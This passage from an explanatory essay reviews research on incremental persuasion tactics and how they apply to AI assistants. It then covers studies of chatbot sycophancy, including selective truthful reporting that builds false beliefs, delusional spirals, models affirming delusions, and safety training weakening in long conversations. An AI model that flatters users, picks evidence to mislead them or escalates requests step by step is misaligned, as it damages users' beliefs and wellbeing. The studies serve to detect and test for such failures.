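Later experiments found a much smaller effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis by Dillard and colleagues, pooled many studies and put the effect at r = 0.17 even under the best conditions. This correlation would be 0 if the small request made no difference, and 1 if everyone who received it agreed to the larger request and nobody else did.

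By the same measure, the telephone experiment had an effect of about 0.32, and the lawn-sign group with the largest effect had about 0.59. With an r of 0.17, answering the soap questions would have raised agreement to the home visit from 22% to about 38%, but Freedman and Fraser found 53%. The small driving sign would have raised agreement to the lawn sign from 17% to about 31%, but they found 76%. In percentage points, the pooled effect is therefore about half as large as the telephone result and a quarter as large as the largest lawn-sign result.

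Chance could explain why the increase in the telephone experiment was larger than the 16 percentage points expected from the meta-analysis. With 36 women in each group, the true increase could plausibly have been anywhere from 9 to 52 points. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the 76%.

Two other meta-analyses, by Beaman and colleagues in 1983 and by Fern and colleagues in 1986, also found small average effects. Beaman's group reported that nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect. In a 1999 review, Jerry Burger argued that the average hides a lot of variation, because some versions of the procedure encourage compliance and others discourage it. The effect tends to be larger when people actually carry out the small request, when someone tells them how helpful they are, and when the large request continues the small one.

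A small request can also make people less likely to accept a larger one. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied whether the same person made both requests and whether the second came immediately or two days later. People who had granted the small request were more likely than a control group to grant the large one, except when the same person made both requests with no delay. They were then less likely to agree than the control group, perhaps because they felt they had just done their share. A chatbot that asks for one favour right after another in the same conversation meets the same conditions.

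Dillard and colleagues found that the effect occurs only with prosocial topics, such as charity or road safety, so a company might gain little by using it to sell subscriptions. They also found that the length of the delay between the two requests made no difference, which is some evidence that the influence of a small favour can last for days or weeks.

Requests from websites and chatbots can also produce the effect. For *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), researchers invited 1,008 people from e-mail lists to visit a humanitarian organisation's website. Visitors were more willing to respond to a request for a donation if an earlier page had asked them to sign a petition. In an online experiment with 153 participants, more people agreed to give a customer-service chatbot feedback on the service if it had asked for something smaller first. Both studies used one small request followed by one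 larger one, as Freedman and Fraser did.

### Why would a small favour matter?

The best-known explanation is self-perception. People partly work out what they are like from what they do, so someone who has signed a petition may conclude that they are the kind of person who supports good causes, and act accordingly when the next request comes. This would explain why signing a petition about scenery made people more likely to agree to a sign about driving, even when a different person made the second request.

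If self-perception explains the effect, refusing a first request should make people less likely to accept a second. *To comply or not comply* describes a field experiment that tested this. Researchers telephoned people and asked some to answer 8 survey questions, which nearly everyone accepts, and others to answer 50, which nearly everyone refuses. Later, a caller from a different organisation asked both groups to answer 30 questions. About half of those who had received the small request agreed, compared with about a fifth of those who had received the large one and about a third of people who had received neither request. The small request therefore appears to have made people more likely to agree and the large one less likely, as self-perception predicts, although each group had only about 30 people.

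Other evidence fits self-perception theory less well. If people learn about themselves from their actions, they should learn more from a more demanding first favour, but Dillard and colleagues did not find that it increased compliance. They did find a weaker effect when people received an incentive for the first request, which makes sense if those people put their behaviour down to the incentive. A later field experiment, *Self‐Inference and the Foot‐in‐the‐Door Technique*, varied the size of the first request and whether people carried it out or merely agreed to it. It found that people may well draw conclusions about themselves, but did not support the strict form of self-perception theory.

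A desire for consistency is the main rival explanation. People may want to live up to a view they already have of themselves, or to avoid looking fickle. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked some students to sign a letter to the president about aid for the homeless and, a few days later, asked them to help with a food drive. The usual effect appeared among students with a clear and stable picture of themselves. Both explanations fit this result, since a person with a clear self-image may be quicker to add a new fact to it and more eager to act in line with it.

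The mechanism determines which small steps by an AI assistant are risky. If self-perception is responsible, the risk comes from what the assistant gets the user to do or say. Asking a user to write two sentences in favour of the law could then influence them more than giving them two paragraphs to read, even if a tester who looked only at the assistant's words would find the request milder.

### Changing the price after someone agrees

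In the low-ball technique, the requester gets agreement first and reveals a drawback afterwards. A car dealer might agree on a price with a customer and then pretend to discover that the car costs $500 more. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this in 1978 by asking students to take part in an experiment that started at 7 a.m. Of those who learned the time before deciding, 24% complied, compared with 53% of those who learned it after saying yes.

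Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, combined 19 published comparisons. When people learned the full terms of a request only after agreeing to it (a low-ball), 53.7% complied, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the full terms at the start. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.21. Burger and Caputo added up the raw numbers from all the studies, which can mislead when studies differ in size, but the average difference across the 19 comparisons is almost the same, at about 22 percentage points. The true effect may be smaller, because the analysis left out unpublished studies, which are more likely to have found no effect.

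Small increases work best. In a 1989 experiment, Wang, Brownstein and Katzev asked every participant for $2 for cancer research, but some had first agreed to a smaller amount.

| First amount | Final amount | Gave $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 (no low-ball) | $2 | 26.3% |
| $1.50 | $2 | 40.5% |
| $1 | $2 | 18.9% |
| 50 cents | $2 | 10.8% |

Each group had fewer than 40 people, so the individual differences are uncertain, but other studies show the same pattern. Burger and Caputo combined the five comparisons in which the cost rose by at least half and found lower compliance after a low-ball (27.6%) than without one (35.5%), though this difference could be due to chance. They suggest that people reject the new price because it is too far above the first one, or because the steep rise makes them feel tricked.

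If the reference point moves here too, so that people compare each amount with the last one they accepted, a patient requester could get around this. Five increases of a third would take a donation from 50 cents to just over $2, and each would be no steeper than the one that worked. But the experiments included only a single increase. Donors might remember the original 50 cents or lose patience at the third increase.

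The explanation also differs from that of the foot-in-the-door effect. Burger and Petty found in 1981 that a low-ball had less effect, or none, when a different person announced the worse terms. So part of the pressure seems to come from feeling obliged to the person who asked, whereas in the lawn-sign experiment the second researcher was a stranger. The low-ball also works less well if the requester interrupts before people can say yes aloud, which suggests that people worry about looking insincere. Cialdini's group thought that choosing freely commits people to the action itself, since the technique worked only when people had been free to refuse.

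Research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict, is a reason to be cautious about that last explanation. The classic theory predicts that people change their attitudes to match their actions mainly when they chose those actions. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a large replication across many laboratories in which attitudes changed whether or not people had a choice. The replication did not test low-balling, so free choice may still matter there for other reasons.

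A low-ball is hard to detect one message at a time. The seller quotes an attractive price in the first message and apologises for a mistake in the second, and honest sellers sometimes make mistakes. A tester who read a thousand conversations and found the same "mistake" in every one would know it was a tactic.

### Asking for too much first

The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order. The requester asks for something so large that people refuse, and then asks for less. In 1975, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years as unpaid counsellors to young offenders. Everyone refused. The researchers then asked them to accompany a group of young offenders on one two-hour trip to the zoo, and 50% agreed. When the researchers asked other students only about the zoo, 17% agreed. Among students who heard about the larger commitment but did not have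 to refuse it, 25% agreed, so comparing the trip with a larger request did not produce the full effect. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the study decades later in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* and again found that the technique worked.

The usual explanation is that people feel they should respond to a concession with one of their own. As with the foot-in-the-door effect, the average effect across studies is much smaller than the first study found, and it is easier to get people to say yes than to get them to follow through.

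| Meta-analysis | Effect on saying yes (r) | Effect on doing it (r) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) | 0.126 | 0.052, not significant |
| *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) | 0.14 | 0.08 |

If half of people would comply anyway, correlations of 0.14 and 0.08 mean increases of about 14 and 8 percentage points.

The door-in-the-face technique is a problem for any attempt to add up influences one exchange at a time. Nobody accepted the request for two years of counselling, so a tester who scored it by acceptance would give it zero, even though it tripled the number of people who accepted the next request. Whether a refusal helps the second request also depends on who makes that request and when. In the telephone experiment with 50 questions, refusing made people less willing to help when a different organisation called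 later. Dillard and colleagues found that the door-in-the-face technique works only if the second request follows quickly, although delay made no difference to the foot-in-the-door effect.

### Fifteen volts at a time

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, run at Yale in the early 1960s, are the most famous example of escalation in small steps. An experimenter told volunteers to give another man an electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test, starting at 15 volts and adding 15 volts each time, up to 450. The shocks were fake and the other man was an actor, but the volunteers didn't know this. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men went all the way to 450 volts.

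The experiment can't show how much the small steps contributed, because it had no comparison group that was ordered to start at 450 volts. They may have helped, since a man who has just given a shock of 300 volts will find it hard to explain why 315 is wrong. But small steps were clearly not enough without an authority who insisted on them. In another version, volunteers had the same 30 switches but could choose the level themselves, and 38 of 40 never went above 150 volts.

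People who refused to continue in Milgram's experiments often did so when the man they thought they were shocking protested. In the 1963 version, nobody stopped until 300 volts, when he first pounded on the wall and five people refused to go on. Dominic Packer reanalysed eight of the experiments in 2008 and found that people who disobeyed were most likely to do so at 150 volts, when the man first demanded to be let out. The increase to 150 volts was no larger than the others, but his demand gave people a reason to reconsider. A chatbot that slowly changes someone's opinion may never give them such a reason.

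### Sliding into dishonesty

Experiments on cheating come closer to isolating the effect of gradual change. David Welsh and colleagues (2015) gave people several rounds of problems and let them report their own scores, so they could cheat for money. For some, the payment per problem rose over the rounds from 25 cents to $2.50. Others were paid nothing until the last round, when they could earn $2.50 per problem. Both groups had the same incentive to cheat at the end, but cheating was about twice as common in the group whose pay had risen gradually. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people find excuses for a small offence and then reuse them for a larger one.

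Dishonesty can also grow when the temptation stays the same. In 2016, Neil Garrett and colleagues reported that people who could profit by misleading a partner about the amount of money in a jar exaggerated more and more as they repeated the task. This resembles the case in which λ is above 1 and influence reinforces itself.

But Nils Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the opposite for bribery. In four experiments using a bidding game, people were more likely to commit a severe act of corruption when the opportunity came suddenly than when they had first committed minor ones. One serious offence may be easier to excuse than a series of small ones, because each small one requires a new decision to do wrong.

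### Would many small requests do more than one?

Suppose an assistant asks a user to share an article about the law and later asks for a donation to the campaign. If 22% of users would donate without the first request, the pooled foot-in-the-door effect suggests that about 38% would donate after it. We can't tell from an experiment with one small request what would happen after five. If each request multiplied the odds of donating by as much as the first, about 93% would donate. If only the first request had an effect, because users already saw themselves as supporters after it, the figure would stay at 38%. It might fall below 22% if users got tired of being asked.

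The request for a donation is also easy to notice. A tester can flag it, and the user knows that someone is asking for money and can say no. Even among the women who had answered the soap questions, 47% refused to let the men in. The move from 30 to 90 involves no such request to notice or refuse. It is also a change in what the user believes, whereas most of these experiments measured only what people agreed to do. Someone may let a stranger put up an ugly sign without caring any more about road safety than before.

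Even so, a developer who wants to know how users will respond to the donation request shouldn't test it only on new users. A better test would randomly assign some users to receive the earlier requests, then ask everyone for the donation. If the two groups responded differently, the developer would know that approving each request separately had missed an effect of the earlier requests. To find out whether the difference keeps growing, the developer would need a third group that received many more requests, and experiments that last for weeks.

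## Can replies that are all true lead someone to a false belief?

An assistant can change what someone believes without saying anything false, because it chooses which facts to mention. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask a chatbot about intermittent fasting. The chatbot tells the one who expects it to work that studies have found clear benefits for weight, and tells the one who suspects a fad that studies find no clear advantage over ordinary dieting. Both replies can be true, since fasting might help people lose weight without working better than other diets, but each person hears only the finding that fits what they already expected.

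A rule that every reply must be true keeps falsehoods out of the whole conversation, but it doesn't guarantee that the user will end up with an accurate belief.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model to explain delusional spirals, in which people grow more and more confident of a false belief while talking to a chatbot. Hundreds of such cases have been reported.

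### One round of the model

A user starts out thinking that vaccines are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. In the model, they are safe. The conversation goes in rounds, each with four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their beliefs. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, such as a new study and a news story about a child's reaction to a flu shot. Each piece independently supports the true view with probability 3/5 and the false view with probability 2/5.
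3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that the chatbot chooses its reply in a given round to please the user. In those rounds, it reports whatever will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion they have just voiced. In the other rounds, it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random. The chatbot has no goal of making the user believe either view.

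A trusting user assumes the chatbot is always impartial. A piece of evidence is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the view it supports is true (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each report multiplies the user's odds on that view by 1.5. After 12 more reports for the false view than for the true one, the odds are about 130 to 1 for the false view, or just over 99% confidence. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral "catastrophic" if the user reaches 99% confidence in the false view within 100 rounds. They chose this threshold to represent the point at which someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

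### A chatbot that reports only facts

Suppose the chatbot cannot invent evidence, and the user keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would report evidence for this view in 40% of rounds. But a chatbot with π = 1 can report such evidence whenever at least one of its two pieces supports the false view. Both pieces support the true view in 36% of rounds (3/5 × 3/5), so the chatbot can please the user in the other 64%.

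This reverses the direction of the user's belief. Over 100 rounds, the impartial chatbot would give an average of 40 reports for the false view and 60 against it, while the sycophantic one would give 64 for it and 36 against. That net gain of 28 reports for the false view would take the trusting user past 99% confidence in it after about 43 rounds on average. Every report would be true, and most of the evidence the chatbot had would have supported vaccine safety.

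The same calculation works for lower sycophancy rates, again for a trusting user who always voices the false view.

| Sycophancy rate π | Reports supporting the false view | Average movement | Average rounds to pass 99% in the false view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | Towards the truth | – |
| 0.4 | 49.6% | Very slightly towards the truth | – |
| 0.5 | 52% | Away from the truth | 300 |
| 0.7 | 56.8% | Away from the truth | 88 |
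| 1 | 64% | Away from the truth | 43 |

The direction changes at a π of about 0.42. Chandra and colleagues use a 2025 benchmark to make an order-of-magnitude estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models. That may be too high for this purpose. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that models in the benchmark behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%.

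Users in the full model sometimes voice the true view, which protects many of them. When a user says that vaccines are safe, the factual chatbot with π = 1 can find supporting evidence in 84% of rounds. Averaged over both views a user might voice, users who are less than about 71% sure of the false view move towards the truth, while those who are more sure move away from it. A user who starts undecided passes that threshold after three more reports for the false view than for the true one. In the model, about 15% of trusting users would eventually pass 99% confidence in the false view, compared with less than 1% if the chatbot were impartial.

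Even if every reply is true, the user's resulting belief may therefore be false. The trusting user's reasoning would be sound if the reports were a fair sample of the evidence, but a rule that each reply must be true doesn't require the chatbot to select them fairly.

### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1. When the chatbot could invent evidence and the sycophancy rate was 1, half of the trusting users became at least 99% sure of the false view. Such a chatbot gives users no information about vaccines, so they become certain of whichever view they happened to voice at the start.

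Spirals were already significantly more common at π = 0.1 than with an impartial chatbot, even when the chatbot could report only facts, although spirals were then rarer overall. At such a low rate, beliefs still move towards the truth on average, but more slowly, so an unlucky run of misleading evidence is more likely to carry someone past 99% confidence in the false belief.

The researchers also tested a chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above 0. Evidence invented at random is as likely to contradict the user's latest opinion as to support it, so errors don't compound in the same way.

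### Users who know about the flattery

In another set of simulations, the user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic (π). The user has to estimate π and the safety of vaccines at the same time.

Knowing the chatbot's strategy can change how much weight a user should give a true report. Suppose a user says that vaccines are dangerous and knows that the chatbot is factual, with π = 1. If it reports evidence that vaccines are dangerous, the user should multiply the odds on that view by only about 1.3 instead of 1.5, since the chatbot could probably have found such evidence even if vaccines were safe. But if it reports evidence that vaccines are safe, the user should multiply the odds on their being safe by 2.25, because the chatbot reports such evidence only when it has none that they are dangerous. A user who reasons this way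 will move towards the truth on average, even though the same 64 welcome and 36 unwelcome reports would mislead a trusting user.

Users who had to estimate π did much better than trusting users, but spirals still occurred. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the chart of their results runs only to 1.5%, compared with 60% on the chart for trusting users. When the chatbot could invent evidence and π was between 0.1 and 0.5, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. They became rarer from 0.6 upwards, because users noticed the frequent flattery and stopped relying on the replies.

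The factual chatbot's sycophancy was harder to detect. It caused significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot at every π from 0.2 upwards, and it misled these users more than the chatbot that could invent evidence did. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy leaves fainter statistical traces in a selection of real facts. At π = 1, a chatbot that can invent evidence never contradicts the user, but the factual one has to in 36% of the rounds in which the user voices the false view, which makes it look more independent.

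These users can be misled only so often, though, because their picture of the chatbot's strategy is correct. When they are 99% sure of something, they are right at least 99% of the time on average, so at most about 1% of them can become 99% sure of the false view, averaged over the sycophancy rates they consider possible. The title's claim about ideal Bayesians is correct, but most of the spirals in the simulations happened to users who reasoned perfectly from a mistaken assumption about the chatbot.

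### The prosecutor and the judge

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to the judge in an economic model. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so she would convict nobody with no evidence and 30% of defendants with perfect evidence.

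The prosecutor can do better by choosing what kind of investigation to carry out. Out of 100 defendants, he designs one that will point to guilt for all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she concludes that a defendant it points to has a 50% chance of being guilty. She therefore convicts all 60, half of whom are innocent.

The prosecutor hasn't changed the judge's average belief. She thinks 60 defendants each have a 50% chance of being guilty and is certain the other 40 are innocent, which still averages 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor can't shift the average belief of any rational judge who knows how he gathers evidence. But he can arrange the evidence so that in more cases she is just confident enough to convict. Similarly, a sycophantic chatbot can make an informed user more likely to pass 99% confidence without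 changing the average belief of such users.

The comparison isn't exact, because the prosecutor must report everything his investigation finds, whereas the chatbot withholds one of its two pieces of evidence in every round. The prosecutor also wants a particular verdict, while the chatbot supports whatever the user said last.

### Growing surer without learning anything

Batista and Griffiths reach a similar result for questions with any number of possible answers. In their model, a user has some initial evidence d₀ and considers several hypotheses. The user picks one of them, again in proportion to how likely they think it is, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example d₁ of what we would expect to see if that hypothesis were true. The user mistakes the example for a fresh observation of the world and updates by Bayes' rule. For every hypothesis h,

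E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

The left side is the probability the user gives to h after the reply, averaged over the hypotheses they might have picked and the examples they might have received. The right side is the probability they gave to h before the reply. So on average, users get no closer to the truth, however many exchanges they have.

Individual users still become more certain. If many users each start by giving the correct hypothesis a 30% probability, about 30% of them will end up certain of it, and the other 70% will be certain of something false. None of them would notice anything odd, because the examples follow exactly the pattern their beliefs predict.

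To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths had 557 participants play a guessing game with the model GPT-5.1. Participants tried to find the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by 2". In each of three rounds, participants saw a set, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right.

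The researchers told the model to show one group sets that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12, and another group sets that broke it, such as 2-8-14. Both kinds followed the real rule, so even the group that received only confirmation saw nothing false.

| How the model chose the sets | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
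| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group had a chatbot that praised their thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

Participants who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as those who used the model without special instructions, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on confidence is also clear. But the difference in discovery rates between the groups that saw confirming sets (8.4%) and contradicting sets (14.1%) could easily be due to chance. People in the random group were also the most likely to leave without giving a final rating, which may have affected the comparison. And because people have little at stake in a five-minute game about even numbers, the experiment can't show how they would respond to months of agreement about their health or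 their family.

### How much of this applies to real users?

The user in Chandra and colleagues' model considers one yes-or-no question and gets evidence only from the chatbot. The researchers chose parameters they considered plausible rather than estimating them from user data. They report that other values change how common spirals are but not the pattern across conditions. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* calls the model's distance from real conditions the biggest caveat, and notes that the model can't be used to estimate how often spirals happen. The researchers argue that if even a perfect reasoner is vulnerable, it shouldn't be surprising if people are too. But real people may be safer in some respects, since they can ask a doctor or lose interest.

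Later models relax some of these assumptions. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), which adds the influence of friends and neighbours, describes a version by Gallacher in which the sycophancy rate is not fixed. The chatbot becomes more sycophantic when this satisfies the user, and spirals develop faster. Cheng and Reshidi show that a company might choose sycophancy even if agreement earned it nothing. In their model, the company wants its chatbot to look as reliable on every topic as advertised. If users check surprising answers much more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by moving some answers closer to what users already believe.

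Ghosh and colleagues added outside evidence to their model of conviction, in which agreement can push a user past a threshold. They found that strong, genuine evidence can pull even a firmly convinced user back. But if the chatbot selects real sources to match the user's opinion, those sources strengthen the feedback, and the effect grows with the user's trust in them. Evidence from elsewhere may also become less persuasive. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) describes how some users might come to trust a chatbot over outside sources, or to feel that mainstream knowledge is irrelevant compared with what they have worked out with it.

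The best evidence against a general tendency to spiral comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a pool of 30 that included investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 SD closer together than those who did not. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. Even when Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot much more sycophantic, it did not significantly widen the gap compared with no chatbot.

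Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and allow for it, as the informed users in the simulations did. Consistent with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among other participants. But participants discussed each decision in a separate conversation and never returned to the chatbot with an opinion it had already strengthened, which is how a spiral would develop. An average over 1,500 people could also hide a few who became more extreme.

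Requiring chatbots to be truthful seems to help, even if it isn't enough. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that chatbots could talk people into conspiracy theories, but were far less effective when told to use only accurate information. This fits the simulations, in which factual chatbots caused fewer spirals among trusting users.

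Testers would have to compare conversations to catch a chatbot that misleads by selection, as they would in the earlier example of loan advice to a bereaved user. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting several conversations on the same question, each leaning slightly towards a different answer, and checking whether the chatbot offers conflicting evidence.

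## What happens to chatbots and their users in long conversations?

In the mathematical models of delusional spirals, the chatbot usually follows the same rule in every round and only the user changes. As a real conversation gets longer, the chatbot may also change and stop behaving as its developer trained it to, while the user grows more certain of a false belief. Each change can reinforce the other. Researchers can test how a conversation's length affects the chatbot by giving it the same message after a short history and after a long one, but much of the evidence about delusional users comes from chat logs and medical records.

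### Safeguards that weaken

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions wanting to die, but after many more messages give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. A test that checks only first replies would miss this failure. OpenAI gave no figures for how often it happened.

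Researchers also had few figures. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work on chatbots and mental health mostly tested the general quality of therapeutic replies, or whether a model noticed a crisis in a single message.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of length by replaying real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave newer models each conversation up to one of the user's messages, had them write the next reply, and used an AI judge to score it. They then moved on to the user's next message in the original transcript, so the new replies never affected the rest of the conversation.

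Replies to users who expressed suicidal thoughts failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with histories of up to 20 messages, and 41.1% of the time when the researchers added the 350 messages that came before. The user's latest message was the same in both cases, so apart from chance and errors by the judge, the difference must come from the longer history.

### Why would a longer history change a model?

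Each time a model writes a reply, it processes the earlier messages in the conversation again and adapts to the patterns in them. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's trained parameters. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto et al., 2026) notes that the original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the start of a long conversation. Some later models can process more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and several also keep memories from one conversation to the next. This helps with long projects, but it also means that weeks of delusional claims, and of the chatbot's own agreement with them, can shape the next reply.

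*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a long history can move a model's stated views. The researchers asked models questions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked the same questions again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its answer 54.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 24.9% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's ratings moved an average of 29 points away from its original position.

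Models' answers also changed when nobody argued with them. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions. When models instead searched for material and wrote a report, they changed between 1.7% and 10.8% of their answers.

Geng and colleagues also had models choose between actions that implied a view, such as booking a vegan restaurant. In conversations of two to ten rounds, the models' stated views shifted early and then settled, while their choices of action kept shifting. A tester who only asked for a model's opinion might therefore conclude too soon that the model had stopped changing.

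These percentages don't measure harm, since a model that changes its answer after a good argument may be improving. They may also overstate how easily models change their answers in general, because the researchers chose safety questions on which the two debating models initially disagreed.

### The same claim, alone and in conversation

A chatbot can affirm a delusion in conversation even when it is able to recognise the problem. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them in Conversation*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model with simulated users. When a model affirmed a claim in conversation, it still criticised that claim correctly when Luthra presented it alone.

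Luthra then tried to correct the models partway through by telling them to be honest, telling them that their replies had made the user more confident, or asking them to assess their own behaviour. Each correction led to explicit pushback, but the models went back to affirming the claims within a few turns once the simulated user resumed the original line. A tester who checked only the reply after the correction would have concluded that it had worked.

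Luthra's best explanation is that the model follows the example of its own earlier replies, so one correction can't outweigh many turns of agreement. Luthra hasn't tested this, and most of the corrections were tried on only one model. *DelusionEval* suggests the explanation may be incomplete. An extra 100 messages of history raised the share of replies with delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the chatbot had already produced such content. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

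Models can also yield to users on simple facts. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on tests that repeated the same false statement to seven models within a conversation. Depending on the model, 0.08% to 12.3% of replies affirmed it. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the statement, so agreement doesn't always increase steadily as a conversation gets longer. But a user who wants agreement may need the model to agree only once. If replies were independent, a model that agreed 12.3% of the time would have a 73% chance of agreeing at least once in ten attempts.

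### Does a longer history always make a model worse?

Nicholls and colleagues found that the same conversation history can make one model more dangerous and another safer. In a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5, a researcher played Lee, a fictional user with depression who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name "Anima" and claimed to be conscious, and Lee believed he could edit reality.

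The researchers then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by a test message. In one test message, Lee proposed to stop taking his psychiatric medication. Human raters who didn't know which model they were reading scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for protective behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

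| Model | Average risk | Average protection | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | More risk |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | More risk, less protection |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | More protection |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Less risk, more protection |

With no history, GPT-4o scored 0.77 for risk and said that it had no emotions or consciousness. With the full history, it scored 2.12 and called itself "an emergent mind". The two safer models intervened more strongly when given the same material. They often drew on the established relationship, for instance by taking responsibility for earlier mistakes so that Lee wouldn't feel betrayed by the change of course.

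Long conversation histories therefore don't have to weaken safeguards. Short tests can still mislead, because they would underestimate the danger from GPT-4o and miss much of the protection that Claude and GPT-5.2 offer.

The study used one invented conversation and usually one reply per test message. All five models also received a history that GPT-5 had written. This design shows how a model behaves after a conversation has gone wrong, but not whether that model would have let it go wrong. Moore and colleagues' replays have the same limitation.

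### What have companies changed?

After its admission, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and to introduce parental controls. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reports that satisfactory responses rose from 77% to 91% for conversations about suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence. OpenAI also reported that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations.

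OpenAI later added "safety summaries" to ChatGPT to address risks that emerge over time. These summaries carry important context from earlier messages into later replies. With GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI found that safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. OpenAI has also developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

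Outside tests suggest that newer OpenAI models behave better, but don't show which change was responsible. When *DelusionEval* replayed the same passages, 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies contained delusional content, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason lowered the rate by only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This casts some doubt on reasoning as a remedy, although OpenAI's reasoning models may also have had better safety training.

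Newer and larger models from other companies were not consistently safer. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond with the user in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

Comparing a new model's replies with those in the original transcripts would exaggerate progress. Delusional content appeared in 86.2% of the original chatbot replies but in only 50.3% of GPT-4o's new replies to the same messages, even though GPT-4o had written most of the originals. One reason is that the researchers had picked passages in which the chatbot behaved badly, and new replies to the same messages will usually look better.

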